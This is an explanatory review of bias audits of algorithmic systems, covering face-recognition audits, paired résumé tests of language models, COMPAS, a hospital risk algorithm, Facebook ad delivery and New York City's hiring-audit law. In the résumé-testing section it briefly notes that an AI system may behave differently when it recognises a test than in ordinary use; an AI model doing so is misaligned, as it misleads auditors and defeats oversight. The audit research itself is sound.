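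| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and error for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points. Raji and Buolamwini treat this as evidence that publicly naming companies prompts them to improve their systems. The timing supports this interpretation, as does the fact that error fell most where the first audit had found it highest.

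The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody had tested those two on the same photographs before, so they may have been improving at the same pace from a worse start. The named companies were also not chosen at random. Publicity probably sped up the updates, but three named companies and two unnamed ones are too few to estimate by how much.

### What companies fix, and what the test costs

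A year later, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) provided better evidence on publicity in *Saving Face*. They assembled CelebSET, a set of photographs of 80 celebrities, with 20 people in each combination of sex and lighter or darker skin. It has ten smiling and ten unsmiling photographs of each person. In October 2019 they tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, on five tasks that included guessing a person's gender and age.

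| Gap in accuracy between the best and worst group, percentage points | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost closed the gap on gender, the task for which earlier audits had named them, but not the gap on age. Clarifai had a wide gap on gender. Comparing two tasks within one company is more informative than comparing companies, because a firm with the same resources for both tasks fixed one problem and left the other. The paper suggests that outside audits may push companies to fix only what the auditors tested.

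Age is harder to guess than gender (Microsoft's system came within eight years only 74 per cent of the time), so there was more room for a gap between groups. The groups in CelebSET also differ in age. Microsoft's 29-point gap is between the lighter-skinned women, who average 32 years, and the darker-skinned women, who average 37. Part of that gap may reflect the women's ages rather than their skin, and a labelled set cannot remove this ambiguity.

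*Saving Face* mainly warns about how such audits can affect the people and products involved. A company can tune its product to the test. The photographs in CelebSET come from a public collection, so any company can add them to its training data and raise its score without improving the product for other faces. *Saving Face* says CelebSET will inevitably become obsolete this way. Keeping a test set secret would delay the problem, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking the auditor's work.

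Companies can also make their products harder to test. IBM removed face recognition from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos put its product behind an expensive paywall after the re-audit. Both steps keep casual developers away from a flawed product, but large customers may continue to use it when auditors can no longer afford to test it.

These tests also burden the people in the photographs. To get equal numbers from each group, an auditor has to use a larger share of the pictures from groups that have fewer of them. White celebrities account for about 82 per cent of the images in the collection behind CelebSET and Black celebrities for 7 per cent, so a Black celebrity was more likely to be included in the test than a white one. None of the 80 celebrities in CelebSET had agreed to be included. An opt-out helps little when people do not know they are in the set, and each removal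 would make new results harder to compare with old ones.

The paper warns, as Sloane does, that audits can legitimise harmful technology, and it counts gender classification among the tasks that can hurt people even when the software does them correctly. It advises treating such a test as a low bar, so that failing can justify halting a product but passing cannot justify deploying it. This seems right for any labelled set, because a failure on real photographs is a real failure, while a pass is little evidence about faces, tasks and groups that the auditor left out.

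### Paired résumé tests of language models

Language models made matched pairs easy to produce, and since 2024 researchers have used such pairs to test how a model treats the same applicant under a man's name and a woman's name. Their results differ on which sex benefits.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that three embedding models more often favoured men's names than women's. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists, so a recruiter can use one to find the résumés closest to a job description. The researchers took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, added first names typical of Black or White men or women to the résumés, and used each model to select the closest 10 per cent for each job. An unbiased model would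 select men's and women's names equally often. In 27 tests, one for each model and occupation, men's names had a statistically significant advantage in 14 and women's names in three, with no significant difference in the other ten.

A larger experiment with a chat model found the opposite. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score each from 0 to 100. They drew names, education and work history at random so that the groups would be equally qualified on average, rather than matching résumés in strict pairs. Women scored about 0.45 points higher than men. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial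 biases* (2025), the same researchers report that all five models they eventually tested scored women higher.

GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average gap of half a point out of 100 means that a few applicants' scores moved by a whole step. If an employer advanced everyone with 80 or more, about 35 per cent of applicants would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than White men, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. If the rate for White men is 35 per cent, the impact ratio between Black men and Black women would be 33.6 ÷ 36.7, or about 0.92. This is above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, so an experiment of this size can detect an effect that would not be flagged under the rule.

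Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the broadest test of newer chat models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They wrote candidate profiles for about 6,000 real US job postings and asked each model whether to call the candidate, with a one-word answer of yes or no. They tested thirteen models, the newest from spring 2026, each on 48,048 pairs of profiles in which a man and a woman had the same record. The gap between men and women depends only on the pairs that received two different answers. GPT-3.5 answered yes only to the man in 1,750 pairs and only to the woman in 827. The difference of 923 pairs is 1.92 percentage points in favour of men. No other model significantly favoured men. Ten favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two showed no gap.

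In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked them to choose a candidate from each pair. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped, so that a stronger CV could not favour one sex. The models chose the woman in 56.9 per cent of 30,690 decisions, and all 22 chose women more often than men.

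The results above favoured women, but Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a consistent advantage for men when they asked models to estimate salaries. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They then had five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimate a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human resources expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher for the men's versions.

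### Why the results conflict

The choice of model cannot fully explain the differing results, because three of these studies tested GPT-3.5. It gave women higher scores in one, selected men for callbacks more often in another, and estimated higher salaries for men in the third. The task may not be the only cause of the change in which gender was favored, because the three teams also used different names and jobs, and perhaps different releases of the model.

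The same comparison weakens Gao and colleagues' conclusion that models favoured White men in 2023 and that later generations reversed this, favouring women and Black applicants. GPT-3.5 is the only 2023 model in their panel, and another team found that it favoured women.

Training probably matters. After a chat model's initial training, developers correct its answers, partly to remove prejudice, in a stage called post-training. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found a slight preference for women and for applicants who are not White, and suggest that post-training overcorrects. The embedding models in the 2024 test fit this suggestion, since they were trained to match texts instead of holding conversations. But those three models had similar architectures and still disagreed, with all three results in favour of women coming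 from one of them. None of these studies compares one model before and after post-training, which would test the suggestion directly.

How the auditor asks for a judgement may matter as much as which model gives it. When Rozado had the same models rate the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was negligible and no single model showed a significant gap. When the models had to choose between two CVs, they selected men 43.1 per cent of the time and women 56.9 per cent, which gives an impact ratio of 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold. The results probably differ because two similar CVs can receive the same rating, but a forced choice allows no ties, so even a slight preference determines the result.

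Models do not always favor women when choosing between applicants, however. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) used résumés without names, in which other details hinted at gender and ethnicity. When models scored and shortlisted applicants, men ranked about one place higher in all four ethnic groups. When models compared two applicants directly, men ranked higher among Chinese and Caucasian applicants but lower among Indian and Malay ones. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who registered their analysis in advance and varied only the name in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests, but switching between rating and ranking produced effects about as large as the demographic ones.

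When a model chooses between two candidates, their order also affects the result. Rozado's models picked the first-listed candidate 63.5 per cent of the time, a stronger preference than the one they showed for women. Swapping the names stops this from distorting the average gender gap, but order can still skew the results for an employer who submits each pair only once. *Fragile preferences* likewise found that order generally outweighs gender, and that individual names also affect the choice. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 64 per cent of trials. An auditor who used only a few names for each sex could easily mistake a preference for particular names for a gender bias.

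The frequency of the names used can decide the result. In their main test, Wilson and Caliskan gave White applicants more common names than Black applicants, in proportion to the US population, and the models favoured White names in 85 per cent of tests. With equally common names, the models favoured Black names in 52 per cent of tests and White names in 22 per cent. The gender result also depends on how the names are grouped. The models favoured men's names overall, but when the researchers compared names of one race at a time, the models favoured women's names more often than men's, in 26 per cent of tests against 19 per cent for White names and 67 per cent against 15 per cent for Black names. Wilson and Caliskan do not explain this.

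The wording around a name affects the results, and a careless auditor would attribute those effects to gender. In Keita and colleagues' main test, the women's résumés had a woman's name, title and pronouns, but also descriptions such as "empathetic" where the men's had "decisive". In a further experiment with 300 résumés and four of the models, the researchers paired men's names with the women's descriptions and women's names with the men's. The results for the recruiter role show how much the names and the descriptions each contributed.

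| Higher salary estimate for men's version, per cent | From name, title and pronouns | From descriptions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Llama | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
| Mistral | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | 1.03 | 0.62 |

For GPT-4o-mini, the descriptions account for the whole gap, which is easier to reconcile with Rozado's finding that the same model leaned towards women when choosing between CVs that differed by name. In the senior role, the name line had a significant effect in only one of the four models, while the descriptions still mattered in all of them. Telling the models to judge by the name alone widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations of model and role, perhaps because the instruction prompted them to use the name.

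The job has a less regular influence. Wang and Wu (2024), in *JobFair*, found seven of ten models biased against men in at least one industry, most of all in healthcare. The models in Rozado's test chose women more often in professions where more women work, with a moderate correlation of 0.48. But the embedding model that sometimes favoured women did so for engineers, sales workers and marketing managers, which are not the occupations with the largest share of women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), set in Japan, suggests the direction of the bias may also depend on gendered language in the job description.

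In most recent tests where chat models judged applicants by name, the models favoured women, but "language models favour women in hiring" is too broad a conclusion. The tests support narrower claims, such as that a specific model, given a particular prompt and pair of names, called women back slightly more often. An auditor of a particular hiring tool should copy the employer's own prompt, order and method of selection, because a different set-up might reverse the result.

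### What constructed inputs leave out

The researchers sent their own prompts to general-purpose models. None of these experiments tested a hiring product as an employer would use it. A vendor building on the same model might add instructions, hide names or combine the model's output with other scores, and any of these changes could remove or create a bias.

The applicants are artificial too. Language models wrote all the CVs in Rozado's test, and the paired candidates were about equally qualified. The test therefore resembles the final round of hiring, where a slight preference can decide the outcome, more than initial screening, where large differences in qualifications may outweigh it. An and colleagues used short, standardised résumés for entry-level jobs and warn that their results may not extend to skilled or managerial work.

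Giving the test applicants identical qualifications makes the causal claim possible, but it also hides some kinds of unfairness. Suppose a tool rejects everyone who has taken a long career break. It would treat a man and a woman with the same break identically and pass every matched test, but it would turn away more women if women take more breaks. The wording of real résumés also differs by gender. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women more often used words like "cared" and "volunteered" and men words like "repaired" and "competed", and these differences correlated with who got hired. A test that changes only the name would miss a bias against such words, and deleting the names would not remove it.

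A paired test also shows only the difference between two versions of an input. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a version of each résumé with no name. One model scored an underqualified candidate's résumé lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name, and another model scored a well-qualified candidate's résumé higher with either. Comparing only the man's and woman's versions could have shown no difference in both cases, even though adding a name had changed the score.

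Screening is also just one stage of hiring. Keita and colleagues' simulation had no vacancy, budget, competing applicants or interview, and in practice a human recruiter might correct a model's preference or add to it. An auditor therefore cannot infer from a gap in callbacks or estimated salaries how many women or men would lose a job. Finally, an AI system may behave differently in a recognisable test than in ordinary use, and an auditor could not detect this difference by adding more test inputs of the same kind.

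## Observation of systems in use

Outsiders can audit a live system by collecting the scores, rankings, prices or adverts it produces for real people. This can show whom the system judges in practice and what happens to them afterwards, which auditors cannot learn from test inputs they write themselves. However, auditors who observe a live system cannot control its inputs. Real defendants or job seekers differ from one another in many ways at once, so a gap between groups seldom has one obvious cause.

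*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 academic audits of public-facing systems. Thirty collected outputs directly from the system, 16 had users collect them, 12 used automated accounts, and only four examined code, though a few combined methods. Thirty audits examined Google and eight examined Facebook, the next most common subject. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), written for regulators of social media, lists similar methods and adds user surveys. Neither list includes public records requests, although one of the most influential audits began with such a request.

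### How outsiders collect the evidence

In a public records request, an outsider uses a freedom-of-information law to obtain data from a government body. This can provide records of thousands of real decisions without the vendor's consent. But these laws seldom apply to private companies, and an agency can release only what it holds. For example, a sheriff's office may have every defendant's risk score but not the formula used to calculate it.

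Scraping means running a program that loads web pages and copies what they display. It suits public rankings, such as those on job sites or academic search engines. Bandy describes how Chen and colleagues scraped candidate searches on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder and found that men ranked higher than women with equivalent features. But a scraper records only what the site displays. The Ada Lovelace Institute mentions a hiring study whose researchers could not obtain workers' locations. Customers may reasonably prefer someone nearby, but in a segregated city distance also correlates with race, so the researchers could not separate the effects of distance and race. Auditors often have to guess a worker's gender or race from a photograph, which introduces errors. A small change to the site's layout can also break the program.

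Some companies offer an application programming interface (API), through which other programs can request data. An API breaks less often than a scraper, but the company decides what the API returns, and the results may differ from what users see on the site.

Neither method reveals much about personalisation, because the auditor usually sees the page as a new visitor would. To study personalisation, auditors can use automated accounts, known as "sock puppets" in earlier audits. They give each account a different browsing history and compare what the platform shows it, which comes closer to an experiment. In a study that Bandy summarises, Asplund and colleagues built accounts that imitated the browsing of different racial groups. Accounts imitating white users received more housing adverts, while those imitating African Americans received more adverts for predatory rent-to-own schemes. The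 auditor has to check that the platform has inferred the intended identity, and even a convincing account only approximates a real user.

Results from automated accounts also need a baseline. Eriksson and Johansson found that about eight in ten of the artists Spotify recommended to their accounts were men. Whether this is unfair depends partly on what share of the available artists are men and on whether the auditor thinks a recommender should reproduce that share or correct it.

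In data donation, real users record what a platform shows them, often through a browser extension. The Markup paid more than 2,000 Americans to install a custom browser that captured their Facebook and YouTube pages. Donated data is the best evidence of what people see. A study of 350 Dutch users in Bandy's review found no substantial differences from personalisation across 27 political and social queries, although many scholars had feared that search engines would confine users to results they agreed with.

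Donated data are still incomplete. The Markup's browser ran only on desktop computers, so it missed what people saw on their phones. Its reporters also warned that a difference between two groups' feeds did not prove that Facebook had targeted those groups, since a feed depends on the user's friends and many other factors the browser did not record. Recruiting a varied panel is expensive, and the auditor must protect the privacy of participants and everyone whose posts appear on their screens.

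Surveys are cheaper, but respondents misremember what they saw or give the answer they think the researcher wants. Surveys work better for finding problems to investigate than for measuring them.

Finally, an organisation that uses a system can share its records with outside researchers. These records can provide the inputs, outputs and eventual outcomes together, which the other methods rarely do. However, the organisation can refuse to share them, and organisations with something to hide have the most reason to refuse.

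### ProPublica's study of COMPAS

COMPAS, sold by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10. ProPublica studied it in Broward County, Florida, which used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method.

The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. Misspelt names and wrong dates caused some false matches. In a random check of 400 cases, the reporters found an error rate of 3.75 per cent.

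ProPublica next had to define reoffending. Northpointe's guide describes the score as predicting a new offence within two years, so ProPublica counted anyone whom police arrested for a new crime within that time. It left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. Arrests are an imperfect proxy for crime. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will have more arrests for the same conduct, and comparing scores with arrests cannot correct for this.

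A defendant in jail has little chance to reoffend, so a decision informed by the risk score also affects the outcome the auditor measures. ProPublica excluded time in custody from the two-year follow-up period, but nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated both medium and high scores as flagging a person as risky, which gave these results.

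| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

Among people who did not reoffend, the COMPAS score flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants, which gives false positive rates of 45 and 23 per cent. The score missed 28 per cent of Black reoffenders and 48 per cent of white ones, so the false negative rates differed in the opposite direction. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The gap in false positives remained when the reporters raised the cut-off and counted only high scores as flags. Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as white ones to be flagged.

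Northpointe responded by using the same table to calculate the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged defendants who reoffended. It was 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants. By this measure, a flag meant roughly the same for both races and, if anything, slightly understated the risk of Black defendants. Other critics of ProPublica checked calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate regardless of race, and found that COMPAS satisfied it.

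Northpointe's standard gives a less favourable result for gender. ProPublica estimated that 47.5 per cent of women with a high score reoffended within two years, against 61.2 per cent of men. A judge who treated a high score as equally serious for women and men would overestimate the women's risk. The company sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why both sides can be right

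*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the two calculations conflict for a mathematical reason. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend, and let FPR and FNR be its false positive and false negative rates.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one. Multiplying the correct flags by this ratio gives the number of false flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

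FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that a score has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.4 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of those who reoffend) | 300 | 240 |
| All flags (60% of them correct) | 500 | 400 |
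| Falsely flagged | 200 | 160 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 27% |

The score is equally reliable for both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but people in group A who do not reoffend are 50% more likely to be flagged than those in the other group. When base rates differ, no imperfect score of this kind can equalise all three measures, except in trivial cases such as a score that never flags anyone wrongly.

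In ProPublica's data the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so Northpointe could not have equalised both error rates while keeping the PPV equal. The difference in base rates accounts for only part of the disparity in false positive rates. With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 for both races, those base rates would produce false positive rates of about 42 and 26 per cent, a gap of 16 points. The actual gap was 21 points, mainly because COMPAS also missed a much larger share of white reoffenders. The identity therefore shows only that some disparity was unavoidable under Northpointe's standard.

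It also leaves open which standard to adopt. A judge deciding about a flagged defendant wants to know how often flagged defendants reoffend, which is the PPV. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate. Chouldechova connects that rate to punishment with a hypothetical policy that gives everyone flagged a maximum penalty and everyone else a minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the races then equals the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added a year in custody, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend, on average, about two and a half months longer in custody than their white counterparts.

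ProPublica, the auditor, and Northpointe, the auditee, chose different measures, and both calculated them correctly. ProPublica's figures show that false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants, but not that race itself raised anyone's score. A regression that adjusted for age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending found Black defendants 45 per cent more likely to get a medium or high score, but it could not adjust for everything on a questionnaire of more than 130 questions. Northpointe gave ProPublica only the basics of its formula, which included education and employment, and kept the specific calculations secret.

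### An error in the published data

ProPublica released its data, and researchers adopted it as a standard test for new fairness methods. Three years later, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake by plotting when each person had received a score. The criminal records ran to 1 April 2016, so anyone assessed after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica kept these people in its two-year file only if they had reoffended. The file therefore contained 998 too many reoffenders, which raised its overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent.

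| Per cent | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51 | 43 | 39 | 30 |
| PPV | 63 | 55 | 59 | 49 |
| False positive rate | 45 | 45 | 23 | 23 |

ProPublica's main finding still holds, because the false positive rate counts only people who did not reoffend, and the mistake did not affect them. The correction weakens Northpointe's reply more, because it widens the gap in PPV from four points to six and shows that a flag is wrong about half the time for white defendants. Northpointe had reanalysed the same file without noticing the mistake. Barenstein could find it only because the reporters had published their data, which is a good reason for auditors to publish theirs when privacy allows.

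### What a hospital's records revealed

Court records gave ProPublica scores and outcomes, but not the reason for the disparity. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, went further because a hospital gave the researchers access to its records. They examined a commercial program that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments.

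The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. For each patient, the researchers had the risk score, the insurance claims used to calculate it, later costs, and medical records with diagnoses and laboratory results.

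Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This happened because the algorithm predicted costs instead of medical needs, the objective that Ragnedda and Ruiu criticise, and the health system spends less on a Black patient than on an equally sick white one. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12 per cent more.

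To estimate the size of the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients just above the cut-off for extra help with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but it came from swapping patients in the simulation. A retrained algorithm might not remove all of the disparity.

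Black-box access would probably not have been enough to reveal the problem. If the program did not use race as an input, patient records that differed only in race would have received identical scores. Comparing the scores with later costs would not have revealed the problem either, because the program had learned to predict cost and did so competently. The researchers needed to know the program's objective, and they needed an independent measure of health, which was in the hospital's files.

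The evidence comes from one hospital, so it cannot show how large the gap was elsewhere, although any health system using the same program had the same reason to worry. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need, so the researchers examined test results too, such as blood pressure and markers of diabetes. These likewise indicated worse health among Black patients.

### Experiments on a live platform

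Advertising is harder to observe because people do not know which adverts they have missed. On Facebook, the advertiser writes the advert, chooses an audience and sets a budget, and Facebook decides which members of that audience see it. Each time Facebook has a space to fill, it runs an auction in which an advert it considers more relevant to the user can beat a higher bid.

In 2019, the US housing department sued Facebook over discrimination in housing adverts. Facebook replied that the department had no evidence that Facebook's advert delivery system played a part. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) produced such evidence in *Discrimination through optimization* by placing adverts themselves. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of adverts, gave competing adverts the same target audience, and read the delivery statistics that Facebook gives advertisers. These statistics break down viewers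 by gender but not by race, so the researchers developed their own method for estimating race.

Budget alone changed who saw an advert. The audience for identical adverts ranged from over 55 per cent men on the smallest budgets to under 45 per cent men on large ones, probably because other advertisers bid more for women's attention. Content had a much larger effect. Adverts about bodybuilding could reach an audience of over 80 per cent men, and adverts about cosmetics one of over 90 per cent women.

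These differences might have arisen because men and women reacted differently to the first few showings and Facebook adjusted. To test this, Ali and colleagues made the pictures more than 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but a computer could still read the image. Facebook still delivered the adverts to different audiences depending on the hidden picture. Users could not have been reacting to pictures that were invisible to them, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would want them.

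The researchers then advertised real jobs and housing. With identical targeting, their adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent men and 72 per cent white. The audience was 85 per cent women for supermarket cashier jobs and 75 per cent Black for jobs at taxi companies. These are the most extreme results, and they describe the team's own adverts, not job adverts in general. The experiment also cannot show whether women who missed the lumber advert saw equally good jobs instead. It does show that an employer who targets everyone can still reach mostly men, which an auditor could not discover by inspecting the employer's choices. Bandy cites a similar finding by Lambrecht and Tucker, whose gender-neutral adverts for science and technology careers reached fewer women than men.

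Another difficulty with observing chatbots is that they write a new answer for each user, so there is no common page to scrape and outsiders usually have to ask the questions themselves. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports such a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked about the news and judged more than 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent, most often in how the assistant handled its sources. The figure applies to questions that journalists chose and to models that have since been replaced. The broadcasters also had an interest in the result because they compete with chatbots for their audience, though the scale of the test makes the result hard to dismiss.

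### Legal limits and the right to data

Most platforms' terms of service forbid scraping and fake accounts, so an outside auditor may have to break a contract to do the work. The platform can then sue or close the auditor's account. In the United States, researchers also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. The Supreme Court considered the Act in *Van Buren v. United States*, which concerned a police officer who misused a database he was entitled to search, but it did not rule on scraping or research accounts. The Ada Lovelace Institute read the case generously in December 2021, when it reported that the Court had ruled that breaking a website's terms does not violate the Act, and that this and other rulings had removed the danger of prosecution. The institute also noted that Britain's Computer Misuse Act might raise similar concerns.

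Platforms can obstruct audits by technical means without needing a legal basis. Facebook's page code changed repeatedly during The Markup's project, sometimes in ways that made the pages harder to scrape, so the reporters had to keep rewriting their software. The institute therefore recommends giving regulators the power to penalise platforms that deliberately disrupt independent audits.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers, including those at non-profit bodies, can request data that are already public on the platform. Vetted researchers, who must belong to a research organisation, can also apply through a national regulator for internal data. They may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights, or the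 platform's measures against those risks.

The right to internal data took effect slowly. The European Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, and researchers could apply from 29 October. Researchers have struggled to get even public data. That October, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Digital Services Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

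The right also covers only large platforms. *Addressing the regulatory gap* points out that the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as hiring tools, gives researchers and civil society no comparable access to data or models. The paper calls for such a right, and for the Digital Services Act to give access to campaigning organisations and investigative journalists as well. Without these changes, a European newsroom repeating ProPublica's study on a local court's risk score would need to use national freedom-of-information law or get the court's consent.

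## Bias audits from employers' records: New York City's hiring law

Employers' hiring software records every applicant, including those the employer rejected, whom an outsider scraping a job site cannot see. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits based on such records. An employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people in the city must have an independent auditor calculate how each sex and racial group fares, and must publish the results. The city enacted the law in December 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, so researchers can now read audits that the law required.

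### What the law requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools". *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a slide deck from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defines such a tool as one that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, bears on an employment decision such as screening, and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets the last condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat a score as one of several equal factors can therefore decide that the law does not apply, and outsiders can hardly check that decision.

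According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the law does not apply to tools that employers use for general outreach to potential applicants or to scan a bank of résumés. Yet at this early stage, Ali and colleagues found some very wide gaps between men and women in who saw a job advert.

An employer may not use a covered tool if its last audit is more than a year old. The rules disqualify auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and those with a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor. A vendor can arrange an audit of its own product, but each employer remains responsible for making sure one exists.

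The auditor's task is mostly arithmetic. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) takes its sex and race categories from the EEO-1, an annual workforce report that large US employers file with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The auditor compares the sexes, then the racial and ethnic groups, then combinations of the two (such as Hispanic women), which the Pymetrics audit left out. For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

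The employer then posts a summary on its website. The part on sex might contain these invented figures.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Sex unknown | 50 | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The summary must give the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown, as the National Law Review notes, but it does not have to include how the tool treated them. The auditor may also omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

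The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied and can keep using the tool, unless someone brings a case under a separate anti-discrimination law. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* requires a verdict, so the calculation alone would not be a complete audit under that framework.

The city does not appear to have changed these requirements since 2023. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the audit requirements. In November 2026, a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), described proposed city rules on fees and chatbots and predicted tougher enforcement. A state audit had called enforcement of the hiring law "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit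 of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

### Where the four-fifths rule stands

Readers of these summaries usually compare the ratios with 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. That rule of thumb comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures and has never been the legal test for discrimination.

The legal test comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the Act forbids some practices that look neutral but exclude one group more than another, even if the employer meant no harm. Congress wrote this doctrine, called "disparate impact", into the statute in 1991, and a case now has up to three steps. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the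 business. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. An impact ratio is mainly relevant to the first step, so a tool with a ratio of 0.7 may be lawful and one with a ratio of 0.85 may be unlawful.

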